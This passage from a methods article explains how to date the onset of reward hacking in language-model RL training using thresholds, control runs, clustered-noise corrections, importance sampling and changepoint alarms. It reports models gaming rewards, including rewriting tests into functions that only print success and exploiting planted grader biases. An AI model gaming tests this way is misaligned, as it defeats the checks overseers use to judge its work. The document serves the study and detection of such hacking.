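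| At least 25% are hacks | growth well under way | 11 | 55 |
| Hacks outnumber correct answers (a = 35%) | hacking overtakes honest success | 10 | 52 |
| At least 50% are hacks | hacking in the majority | 0 | 0 |

The formula can convert one researcher's onset into another's only if you know the slope of the run. Slopes can differ a lot even when only the exploit changes. In one experiment, Prime Intellect asked the model for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different hidden word in each run. The last column below shows the average gain in log-odds per step, calculated from the published figures.

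| Hidden word | Share of answers containing it before training | Steps to reach 50% | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – |

At these average slopes, the climb from 2% to 50% would take about 17 steps for "midnight" and about 61 for "Tuesday". The slope varied somewhat within each run, since Prime Intellect attributes much of the delay for the rarest words to a slow early search. If a paper reports only when the hack rate crossed one threshold, readers can't estimate when it crossed any other.

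### Twelve thresholds at once

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* deals with the problem by sweeping over thresholds. The researchers planted the grader's bias in CHERRL themselves, so they can record both the reward the model trains on and the clean reward it would have received without the bias.

They define onset as the step at which two signals have both emerged. The first is the reward gap, the average difference between the two rewards over all answers at a step. The second is shortcut prevalence, the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut, with its floor of 20 such answers. Requiring both signals dates onset to when the shortcut is common and rewarded. Of the possible meanings of onset, this is closest to the start of sustained growth.

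The date then comes out of five operations:

1. Average each signal over five steps, from two before the current step to two after it, skipping undefined values.
2. Choose three thresholds for the reward gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for shortcut prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs.
3. For each pair, find the earliest step at which both averaged signals are at or above their thresholds. This is a candidate onset.
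4. Take the most frequent of the twelve candidates as the reference onset. If there is a tie, take the earlier step.
5. Report the earliest and latest candidates as the onset interval.

The researchers ran eight combinations of dataset and bias, and hacking emerged in six of them. VerInstruct contains instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench contains medical questions.

| Run | Planted preference | Reference onset | Interval | Width in steps |
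|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench lexical | a stock closing phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| HealthBench self-praise | claims that the answer is good | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| HealthBench tone | polite, reassuring closings | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| VerInstruct self-praise | claims that the answer is good | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| VerInstruct lexical | a family of favored words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct format | a three-part structure | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

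The researchers explain the two widest intervals differently. In the VerInstruct lexical run, some answers already contained the favored words before the model used the shortcut consistently, so the lower thresholds were close to the background rate. In the format run, the model moved gradually from occasional three-part answers to a fixed template.

The steps at which shortcut prevalence crosses a threshold show how an abrupt run differs from a gradual one. Both runs below used a bonus of 0.5, the bias strength in the main experiments.

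| Run | Crossing steps |
|---|---|
| HealthBench lexical | 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103, 60% at step 111 |
| VerInstruct format | 20% at step 171, 25% at step 224, 30% at step 311 |

In the lexical run, log-odds rose by about 0.10 per step both between 20% and 40% and between 40% and 60%, so prevalence closely followed a logistic curve with the same slope as the illustrative one over that range. In the format run, log-odds rose by about 0.005 per step between 20% and 25%, then by 0.003. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% moves the emergence date by 140 steps in the format run, compared with about five in the lexical run. If the later slope continued, prevalence in the format run would take almost 300 more steps to rise from 30% to 50%.

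The format run was slow, probably because the template is hard for the model to produce. When the researchers asked the same 4-billion-parameter model directly for each kind of answer, it produced the required format in 66% of 300 attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other three biases. Because the behavior emerged gradually in that run, no threshold could identify a precise starting point.

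The reference onset is the most frequent of the twelve candidate dates, but it falls at or near the early end of the interval they span. In five of the six runs it is the earliest candidate, and in the sixth it comes one step after the earliest. The tie-break, which picks the earliest of the tied dates, probably explains most of this. If the reward gap is always the slower signal, the four prevalence thresholds make no difference, so the twelve threshold pairs give only three dates, each four times. If prevalence is always slower, they give four dates, each three times. In both cases all the dates tie, and the reference onset is the date given by the loosest thresholds. In the format run it is 142 steps from the late end of the interval, so when the researchers score log-reading agents against it, they also measure each agent's distance from the interval.

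The intervals also depend on how far apart the thresholds are. The bonus is either 0 or 0.5, so the reward gap is half the share of answers that earn it, and gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to shares of 16% to 24%. Those shares differ by only 0.5 in log-odds, so at a slope of 0.1 the interval can't be much wider than five steps unless prevalence or noise delays some of the candidates. The 4-step interval in the HealthBench lexical run shows that the date is stable for thresholds between about 16% and 24%. With thresholds from 2% to 50%, a slope of 0.1 would give an interval of about 39 steps.

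### When the model already hacks before training

In Prime Intellect's experiment, "whisper" was already above 50% and "forgotten" above 2% before the first update, when the model had not yet learned either word as an exploit.

The simplest remedy is a margin over a measured baseline. A margin in percentage points is easy to explain but behaves badly near the top of the scale, where a 20-point margin over 83.59% lies above 100%. A margin in odds does not have this problem. If onset is the step at which the odds of hacking have grown k-fold from their starting value, the logistic curve crosses it at

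t = ln(k)/s

The time a tenfold rise in the odds of hacking takes does not depend on the starting rate. If the log-odds grow by s = 0.1 per step, it takes 23 steps to go from 5% to 34%, or from 83.59% to 98%. Dating emergence this way measures how fast training is pushing the behavior, so it suits comparisons of training pressures, but it is a poor measure of how much the model hacks. It also works badly for rare exploits, since a tenfold rise from 0.09% only reaches 0.9%, about two answers in a batch of 256. A workable rule could require both a tenfold rise in odds and an absolute rate of at least 2%.

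Measuring the baseline takes more samples than people tend to use. Prime Intellect's starting shares match 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 answers out of 640. If they were calculated from 640 answers, the figure for "Tuesday" rests on a single answer, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with a standard error one-fifth as large takes about 25,000 answers. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of their 992 test-overwriting problems before training, about a million in all, so they could also estimate the rate for individual problems.

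A narrower label can sometimes lower the background rate. For the format bias, the CHERRL researchers counted only answers whose overall structure had three parts. They excluded plain numbered lists and groups of three bullets because ordinary answers contain them.

A baseline measured before training can also become outdated, because training changes behavior even when there is nothing to exploit. A control run, with the same training but the flaw closed, shows how much. Golechha, Black and Bloom used such controls in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which reproduced the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues with open models. They measured misaligned behavior on separate tests, not the hack rate, but the same problem applies to hack rates. One control model became slightly more misaligned with no hacks available, so the rise in the corresponding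 hacking run was less clearly significant than it would have seemed in a comparison with the untrained model.

Wong and colleagues do something similar in their medical environment, where the untrained model already agrees with some wrong diagnoses. They stop counting hacked runs there and compare final hack rates with those of a model trained without the loophole. Their improved monitors lowered the rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about that model's level.

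With a control run, emergence can be defined as the first step at which the hackable run's hack rate exceeds the control's rate at the same step by a chosen margin. The hack label has to work on both runs, so the control's answers must also be checked for the exploit, even though it earned no reward there. Several controls with different seeds are better than one, because a single control's hack rate fluctuates randomly. The extra runs are expensive. Deng and colleagues put one training run of a 4-billion-parameter model at about 49 hours of GPU time on average.

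### The case for a low threshold and for a high one

A low threshold buys time to roll back or fix the environment.

Results from Beigi and colleagues suggest that even a low threshold on the hack rate can detect an exploit late. They gave each checkpoint a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and how the exploit worked. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 5, and the checkpoint's score was the share of solutions on which it did well on all three questions. Among checkpoints hacking in under 5% of answers, those with low scores were hacking at about 5% twenty steps later, and those with high scores at 37%. The current hack rate did not distinguish the two groups, and a 5% threshold would have missed both.

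The other main result, a 40-step warning, depends partly on the choice of threshold. The score passed 0.35 near step 124, and the hack rate passed 25% near step 164. The hack rate then reached about 40% at step 180 and leveled off near 65%. A logistic curve through these hack rates reaches 5% around step 130, so a 5% threshold on the hack rate would shorten the warning to about six steps. That estimate depends on the assumed curve shape, and it doesn't affect the comparison between checkpoints with equal hack rates, which is the stronger evidence that the score adds information.

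A low threshold makes the estimated time of emergence less accurate. An error of one percentage point in the measured hack rate moves the 2% crossing by about 5 steps at s = 0.1 and about 26 at s = 0.02, but it moves the 50% crossing by only about 0.4 and 2 steps. False positives and short-lived hacking are also bigger problems at low thresholds.

A high threshold is steadier as long as growth is fast and the ceiling is well above the threshold. It also suits the many people who want to know when the run stopped being useful. In a comparison of recipes, it avoids counting a handful of odd answers as a failure.

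A threshold on the hack rate marks the onset late, possibly long after the damage was done. In the run described by Beigi and colleagues, the share of answers passing the full set of tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Their 25% rule put the onset at step 164. Between those steps, the model produced more and more answers that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the full ones. Those answers did not count as hacks, because a hack had to score below 0.1 on the full tests. A lower threshold on the hack rate would have helped somewhat, but the drop in real performance had to be measured separately.

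A high threshold can also leave a run without an onset. "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of answers when Prime Intellect stopped training at step 100, so the run has an onset with a threshold of 45% but none with 50%. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset in such cases, which can make a prediction look better than it is. For the recipe with the lower learning rate, their simulator and the estimate from five real runs both have zero error in the median onset, probably because few or none of those runs reached 50% and every median was therefore the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error rises from 11.3% to 12.9% and the five-run estimate's from 23.5% to 26.9%, so the simulator is still much more accurate.

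### Onset as a function of the threshold

When the log contains the whole hack-rate series, a report can plot the result for every threshold instead of choosing one. The horizontal axis is the threshold, from just above the baseline to the highest rate the run reached, and the vertical axis is the first step at which the hack rate is at or above that threshold. For a single run, this is the running maximum of the hack rate with the axes swapped, so it takes seconds to make. With the thresholds on a log-odds scale, a logistic run gives a straight line with slope 1/s and height m at the 50% threshold. If the hack rate levels off at a ceiling, the line bends upward and stops.

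The plot is most useful for comparing two recipes. Suppose one has its midpoint at step 100 and a slope of 0.1, and the other has its midpoint at step 120 and a slope of 0.05. The second recipe reaches 2% first, at step 42 compared with step 61, but reaches 50% later, at step 120 compared with step 100. Their lines cross at a threshold of about 12%. A paper using 2% and a paper using 50% would therefore rank the recipes in opposite orders, and each ranking would be correct for its threshold.

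There is a precedent in the evaluation of reinforcement learning algorithms. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that averages over a few runs were giving unreliable rankings. One of their remedies was the performance profile, which plots the fraction of runs that scored above each possible score. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm does better whatever score is considered good enough, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the score chosen.

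The same idea applies to a group of training runs. Each run's score is the highest hack rate it reached by the horizon, the last training step observed. The profile shows the fraction of runs that crossed each threshold. A plot beside it can show the median onset at each threshold, ending where fewer than half of the runs crossed. The median treats runs that never crossed as having an onset after the horizon, so they don't need an invented onset step.

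The first step at which the hack rate crosses a threshold doesn't show whether the rate stayed above it. Golechha and colleagues describe a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to hack, fell to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again, more robustly. They saw this in several long runs and have no explanation for it. A second line on the plot, showing the last step at which the rate was still below each threshold, would reveal such a run because the two lines would be far apart.

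The time hacking takes to rise again also isn't comparable with the time it took at first. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the true reward, its hack rate dropped from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed reward, and the hack rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps originally.

If a summary has room for only one date, it should use a threshold chosen before anyone looked at the run, and include the plot so that readers can see how much the date depends on the threshold. The dates at the lowest thresholds are the least reliable, because over hundreds of steps a batch can exceed 2% by chance alone.

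## Handling sampling noise and gaps between checkpoints

The share of hacks in a batch varies even when the model's behavior doesn't change, so a run can cross a low threshold without any growth in hacking. With 256 rollouts per step, a batch needs at least six hacks to reach a 2% threshold. If the true hack rate stays at 0.5% throughout a run and rollouts are independent, about 0.2% of steps will contain six or more hacks. About a third of such runs will cross the threshold at least once in 200 steps, and more than half will in 400.

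Requiring two consecutive steps at or above the threshold can cut the share of 200-step runs with a false onset to less than one in a thousand. The need for this rule depends on the background rate. At 0.09%, the rate Wong and colleagues measured in their untrained model, a batch would have at least six hacks about once in six million steps, so a single-step rule is safe. At a steady 1%, 4.5% of steps have at least six hacks, and even the two-step rule gives a false onset in about a third of 200-step runs.

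Noise also makes the date too early in runs where hacking does grow, because any batch sampled before the true rate reaches the threshold can cross it by chance. On the illustrative curve (midpoint at step 100, slope 0.1), the true rate reaches 2% at step 61, but the median first batch with six hacks comes at step 59. With a slope of 0.02, the rate stays just below the threshold for much longer, and the median first crossing comes about 30 steps early, when the true rate is only about 1%. Comparing a fast recipe with a slow one by their first crossings of 2% therefore makes the slow one look worse than it is.

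### Why 256 rollouts count for fewer

These figures assume that the 256 rollouts are independent, and they aren't. They are 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, and some prompts invite the exploit more than others, so hacks arrive in clumps. The within-prompt correlation ρ measures the clumping. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if all answers to a prompt get the same label. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave the resulting loss of information as a design effect:

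DEFF = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

With k = 16 answers per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 5.5, so 256 rollouts give about as much information as 47 independent ones.

The 0.3 is an assumption, but correlations of about that size do occur. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

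Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect, which here is a factor of 2.3. The standard error of a 2% hack rate rises from 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points, and that of a 50% rate from 3.1 to 7.3. For a run with a 0.5% hack rate, a 2% threshold is 3.4 standard errors away if the rollouts are independent but only 1.5 if they are clustered. Raising the threshold to about 4% would restore the original margin.

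False crossings become far more common when hacks clump by prompt. A simple model of this clumping, the beta-binomial distribution, gives each prompt its own hack rate. With an average rate of 0.5% and ρ = 0.3, about 97% of prompts produce no hacks in 16 answers, but about one in 240 produces six or more, enough to put the batch over the threshold without hacks from any other prompt. A batch reaches six hacks in about 8% of steps. The table shows the share of 200-step runs with a steady 0.5% hack rate that get a false onset at the 2% threshold.

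| Consecutive steps required | Independent rollouts | Within-prompt correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 68% |
| 3 | under 0.001% | 9% |
| 4 | under 0.001% | 0.7% |

The calculation assumes that each step uses fresh prompts. With the 992 problems of Deng and colleagues, each problem comes back about every 62 steps. But some of their recipes sort the problems by how often the untrained model hacks them. If the most hackable problems come first, many batches in a row will have high hack rates before the model has changed much, and no persistence rule will filter them out.

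Sampling noise also affects high thresholds. In a run that levels off at 40%, as one of Khalifa and colleagues' models did, a batch of 256 independent samples would reach a 50% threshold in fewer than one step in a thousand. With ρ = 0.3, it would do so in roughly one step in twelve, so a rule based on a single batch would soon record an onset that a less noisy measurement would not.

Sampling more answers to the same prompts barely helps. Deng and colleagues varied the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 64, usually with 16 prompts a step. With 16 prompts and ρ = 0.3, going from 256 to 1,024 rollouts raises the effective number of rollouts only from 47 to 51, and more answers could never raise it above 53. Spreading 256 rollouts over 64 prompts, with four answers each, gives an effective number of 135.

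The log shows how clumped the hacks are. Suppose a batch has 16 answers to each of 16 prompts and contains 12 hacks, ten on one prompt and two on another. The hack rate is 4.7%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points. Taking the standard error of the 16 per-prompt hack rates instead gives 3.9 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general formula, which adds the products of the deviations from the mean for every pair of answers in the same cluster to the ordinary variance.

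Sixteen prompts are too few for this correction to work well. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters, below which such error bars tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12%. Pooling four consecutive steps provides 64 prompts but averages over a changing model. Near-duplicate problems belong in one cluster, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which groups each prompt with its paraphrases. In one of its measurements, treating every row as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

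### What each remedy costs in delay

Averaging over neighboring steps is the most common way to reduce sampling noise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a centred five-step window, which does not delay the estimated emergence date on a steady rise because the errors on its two sides cancel. But the average for step 100 needs data from step 102, so this window cannot be used for a live alarm. The live version averages the last five steps and lags by two.

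Exponential averaging, which many training dashboards use to smooth their plots, updates a running value S with each new rate x:

S(t) = 0.9·S(t − 1) + 0.1·x(t)

The weight on a measurement that is j steps old is 0.1 × 0.9^j, so the average age of the data is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 steps. If the hack rate rises linearly, the smoothed curve lags nine steps behind it. The early part of a logistic curve accelerates, which shortens the lag a little. On the illustrative curve, the lag is about six steps at a 2% threshold and eight at 50%.

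| Remedy | Noise compared with a single batch | Delay on a steady rise |
|---|---|---|
| Centred average of 5 steps | 45% | none for the date, but needs 2 future steps |
| Average of the last 5 steps | 45% | 2 steps |
| Exponential average, decay 0.9 | 23% | 9 steps |
| Average of the last 19 steps | 23% | 9 steps |

The noise figures assume that errors at different steps are independent. The last two rows agree because an exponential average with decay 0.9 has the same variance and lag as a plain average of 19 steps. Changing the type of average does little to improve the tradeoff between noise and delay, at least while the rate rises steadily.

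A persistence rule delays the alarm but not necessarily the recorded onset, which can be set to the first step of the qualifying stretch. On the illustrative curve with independent rollouts, the two-step rule typically triggers at step 63 and puts the onset at step 62, while the true crossing is at step 61. Requiring 20 further steps, as *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* does, would use up much of the warning time in a live run. Sequential tests such as CUSUM, which add up small excesses over many steps, are another way to trade a later alarm for fewer false ones.

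A larger evaluation sample reduces noise without using data from other steps. Generating one answer to each of Deng and colleagues' 992 problems takes about as much sampling as four training steps. Because the evaluation covers every problem, its error doesn't include variation from which prompts landed in the batch. At a rate of 2% and ρ = 0.3, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a training batch. Reusing the same problems at every checkpoint also makes comparisons between checkpoints more precise, as it did for comparisons between models in *Who Gets Named*, where every model answered the same prompts.

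The two kinds of measurement work well together. A single batch with six hacks can trigger an evaluation on the full set, and only the result of that evaluation can stop the run. A false crossing then adds about four steps' worth of sampling.

### Runs that fall and rise again

When a hack rate drops back below the threshold, the dating rules can disagree by a hundred steps or more, even without noise. In one run, Beigi and colleagues removed the flawed reward at about step 180 and restored it 80 steps later. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps of removing it, and the run has two onsets at their 25% threshold.

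| Rule | Onset | What it tells you |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing | about step 164 | when the model first hacked this often |
| Above the threshold for two evaluations in a row | about step 164 | the same, with protection against a lucky batch |
| Above the threshold for 40 steps in a row | about step 282, if the second rise lasts | when hacking became lasting |
| Last crossing | about step 282 | when the hacking present at the end began |

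The first stretch above 25% lasted fewer than 36 steps, so a rule that requires a sustained crossing could pick either the first or the second onset, depending on how long the crossing must last. Someone looking for the flaw in the environment probably wants the first onset, while someone asking how the final model came to hack would want both, because the second rise was much faster.

The last crossing comes too late, just as the first comes too early, because noise can push a batch below the threshold after the true rate has passed it. On the illustrative curve, which never falls, the median first crossing of 2% is at step 59 and the median last crossing is at step 66, so a seven-step gap between them is not evidence of a rebound. The last crossing can also change if training continues, because a later dip below the threshold resets it.

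*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes a rebound that looks like the same kind of case. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in a version of the test-overwriting environment. In roughly the first ten steps, the models rewrote the test function in a large fraction of their answers, but the rewritten tests contained real checks that the models' own code failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but with functions that only print a success message, and these hacks dominated the rest of training. The pattern appeared with all five seeds for both models.

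Whether the hack rate fell depends on the label. The share of successful hacks was low during the first phase, since most attempts failed, and rose sharply only around step 25. The share of attempted hacks started high, fell and rose again. *Steering RL Training* counts only successes, so under its label these runs have one onset. The broader label of Deng and colleagues includes rigged test functions that fail, so it would probably count many of the early attempts and, with a low threshold, place the onset at the first step.

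The early attempts, from the first phase, which Wu and Tang call "failed hacking", may not count as hacks, because a function full of genuine assertions looks much like what an honest programmer would write to test a solution. On a mix of easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving legitimately and never reached the third phase. If early attempts were as common there, a first crossing based on attempts would assign an onset date to a run where hacking never took hold.

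### Onset between two checkpoints

Many logs don't contain a hack rate for every step. If a run is evaluated every 50 steps and its hack rate is 0.7% at step 50 and 50% at step 100, the 2% onset lies somewhere between them and is best recorded as "between 50 and 100". Statisticians call such a date interval-censored. Recording it as step 100 makes it 25 steps late on average, if onsets are equally likely to fall anywhere between evaluations. It also makes the onset look later than in an identical run evaluated every ten steps.

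Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide a whole episode. In Wu and Tang's runs, evaluating only at steps 0 and 50 would show many attempts both times and miss the drop between them.

Interpolation narrows the range if the curve is logistic. On the log-odds scale, a straight line through 0.7% at step 50 and 50% at step 100 crosses 2% at step 61. This estimate is sensitive to noise in the first measurement. At 0.7%, a batch of 256 contains 1.7 hacks on average and could easily contain one or four. One hack would move the estimated crossing to step 65, and four would move it to step 53. Clustering or a curve of a different shape would add further uncertainty.

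Resampling is better if the run saved copies of the model. Suppose there is a checkpoint every ten steps. Sampling answers to a fixed evaluation set from the step 70 checkpoint shows whether the exploit emerged by then or later, and one or two more evaluations locate the onset to within ten steps. A checkpoint needs few answers if its exploit rate is far from the threshold, but many if it is close, because a wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining steps. The sampling settings have to match those used in training, because a different setting can change how often a rare exploit appears. Deng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which leaves out the least likely tokens.

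This search assumes that the rate crosses the threshold only once. If the rate rises above the threshold, falls below it, and rises again, the search will find one of the crossings without revealing the others. A safer method is to evaluate a coarse grid of checkpoints first, then search between neighboring checkpoints on opposite sides of the threshold.

The number of answers sampled at each checkpoint matters as much as the spacing between checkpoints. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, two baseline monitors read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. If 20% of answers use a shortcut, a sample of three will include none of them about half the time, so even a monitor that judged every answer correctly could detect the shortcut a full interval late.

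### Hack rates too low for a batch to show

A batch with no hacks is only weak evidence against a rare exploit. If 256 independent rollouts contain no hacks, the true rate could still be up to 1.2% at 95% confidence. If rollouts from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the beta-binomial model raises this limit to about 3.5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that n clean answers multiply the odds favoring a rate p over a lower rate p′ by ((1 − p)/(1 − p′))^n. For 0.1% against 0.05%, one clean batch of 256 multiplies the odds by 0.88, and reducing them tenfold takes about 4,600 clean answers, or 18 batches. The formula assumes roughly independent trials.

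Rates this low matter because training can still amplify the exploit, as it did with "Tuesday" in Prime Intellect's experiment. A run of 400 steps samples about 100,000 answers, so even an exploit with a one-in-50,000 chance per answer will probably turn up.

Importance sampling can in principle measure such rates without enormous samples. You sample from a second model, the proposal, that hacks much more often, and then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The estimate from m answers is

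p̂ = (1/m) Σ E_i · p(y_i)/q(y_i)

where E_i is 1 if answer i hacks and 0 otherwise, and p(y_i) and q(y_i) are the probabilities of the sampled text under the original model and the proposal. As *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased, but how reliable it is depends on the proposal. If the proposal rarely writes the text that leads the original model to hack, most estimates come out far too low and a rare few far too high.

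Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, applied this to 26 kinds of exploit in coding problems. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-20b on 14 of them and tracked its hack rate on others at a series of checkpoints. For the proposal, they trained a second copy, the donor, on exploitative answers without reasoning, then had it write its own reasoning. They gave the first few words of that reasoning to the original model and let it finish. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The donor's openings were also far more probable under the original model.

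To check the estimates, they also measured the rate directly, with 64 answers per problem at the early checkpoints.

| Training step | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Up to step 15, the estimates were about 600 to 100,000 times too low. They were erratic, falling a thousandfold between steps 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose. They did not come within a factor of ten of the measured rate until step 44, when direct sampling already found many hacks. The formula can produce values above 100%, which are impossible as probabilities, because the weights have no upper limit.

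The researchers traced the failure to how early exploits happen. At step 15, 62.5% of the exploits contained no exploit-related words in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at step 44. Most of the early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that ended in code the flawed checker accepted. The donor's openings were about exploiting from the start, and they led to a different and much rarer kind of hack.

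The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. To predict which of 16 combinations of model and exploit would later pass a 10% hack rate, the researchers ranked them by how fast the estimate rose over just the first two or three checkpoints. All six that passed ranked ahead of the ten that didn't. Openings from an unrelated donor model or from Claude did worse. But eight of the ten negatives came from models that had never trained on exploits, which makes the task much easier than telling apart two reinforcement learning runs in the same environment. The researchers chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily and tried no others.

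They also used ordinary fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the earlier attempt, in which Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the "hacks" in that log were honest but buggy answers that passed weak tests. When real exploits are this rare, labelling errors can easily outnumber them, and importance sampling does not correct those errors.

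A few thousand direct samples per saved checkpoint will usually be better for dating an onset. They can roughly measure rates down to about 0.1% without relying on a guess about how the model will cheat. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure lower rates that samples only from the original model and periodically shifts the sampling budget to partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The method still needs a way to recognize promising partial answers, which could be difficult for exploits that begin with ordinary reasoning.

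## Finding onset with changepoint models

A changepoint model assumes that a series behaves one way before some step and another way after it, and picks the step that makes the recorded data most probable. Every such model still contains a threshold, which somebody set indirectly through an assumed rate, a penalty or the detector's error rate. The models are useful because they make explicit how much evidence a rise needs before it counts.

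The worked examples use the illustrative curve (midpoint at step 100, slope 0.1) with 256 rollouts per step. Unless stated otherwise, they use the expected number of hacks at each step instead of random draws, so a reader can repeat them in a spreadsheet.

### A single jump in the rate

The simplest model has one rate p₀ up to step c and another rate p₁ afterwards. If k_t of the n rollouts at step t are hacks, the log-likelihood of a change after step c is

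Σ(t ≤ c) [k_t ln p₀ + (n − k_t) ln(1 − p₀)] + Σ(t > c) [k_t ln p₁ + (n − k_t) ln(1 − p₁)]

For each c, the best p₀ and p₁ are the hack rates before and after it. The estimated onset is the c with the highest total.

On a smooth rise, this amounts to a threshold. A step fits better in the later segment when its hack rate is above the break-even rate

p* = A/(A + B), with A = ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)) and B = ln(p₁/p₀)

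If the illustrative run stops at step 200, the average rate is 6.9% before step 100 and 93.1% after. These averages give a break-even rate of 50%, so the estimated changepoint is step 100, 39 steps after the curve crosses 2%.

The break-even rate depends on both averages, so it moves when the log gets longer.

| Last step in the log | Fitted change | True hack rate there |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | step 90 | 27% |
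| 200 | step 100 | 50% |
| 400 | step 106 | 65% |

Two researchers who fit this model to the same run, one using the log up to step 130 and the other up to step 400, would therefore report onsets 16 steps apart. The estimate also depends on the level at which the hacking rate plateaus. If it plateaus at 40%, the model puts the change at step 91 of a 200-step log, when the rate is 12%. A version that minimizes squared error, as many general-purpose tools do, puts it at step 100, when the rate is 20%, half the plateau.

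The changepoint model assumes a constant rate on each side of the change, and a growing exploit violates that assumption for most of its rise. It also works poorly for live monitoring, because the estimated onset date keeps moving as the rate climbs.

### Several jumps, each with a price

Allowing more than one jump lets the model follow a gradual rise as a staircase, but then something has to stop it from adding a jump for every random wobble. The usual method minimizes

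total cost of the segments + β × number of changes

The cost of a segment is typically minus twice its log-likelihood, and β is the penalty for each change. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced PELT, an algorithm that finds the exact minimum quickly. It works through the series, storing the lowest cost F(t) for the data up to each step t:

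F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + cost of steps s + 1 to t + β]

PELT saves time by dropping any s that can never again be the best place for the last change. The older binary segmentation method splits the series at the best single change and then splits the pieces. It is faster but can miss the minimum, and speed hardly matters for a log of 400 steps.

The choice of penalty β matters a great deal. Common choices are AIC, with β = 2p, and BIC, with β = p ln N, where p is the number of parameters each change adds and N is the number of data points. A change in the hack rate adds two parameters, its position and the new rate. With 200 steps as the data points, BIC gives β = 10.6. Counting the 51,200 rollouts instead is equally reasonable and gives β = 21.7. If hacks clump by prompt, the noise in the cost grows by roughly the design effect, which was 5.5 in the previous section's example, so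 β should grow by about the same factor.

| Penalty β | First change | True hack rate there | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 (BIC, counting steps) | about step 40 | 0.2% | about 16 |
| 21.7 (BIC, counting rollouts) | about step 45 | 0.4% | about 12 |
| 58 (BIC, adjusted for clumping) | about step 53 | 0.9% | about 9 |

None of these changes corresponds to an event in the run, because the curve grows at a constant slope throughout. The staircase is the best approximation of that curve with flat pieces. In a real log, noise would scatter the earliest dates widely, because a batch at step 40 contains 0.6 hacks on average.

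### Alarms that run during training

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is designed for live use. The user chooses a normal rate p₀ and a bad rate p₁, and each batch with k hacks gets the score

z = k ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − k) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The score z is positive if the batch is more probable at p₁ than at p₀. The running total is S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z), and an alarm is raised when S reaches a limit h. The floor at zero prevents a long clean stretch from pushing S far below zero, which would delay a later alarm. The estimated onset is the first step after S was last at zero before the alarm.

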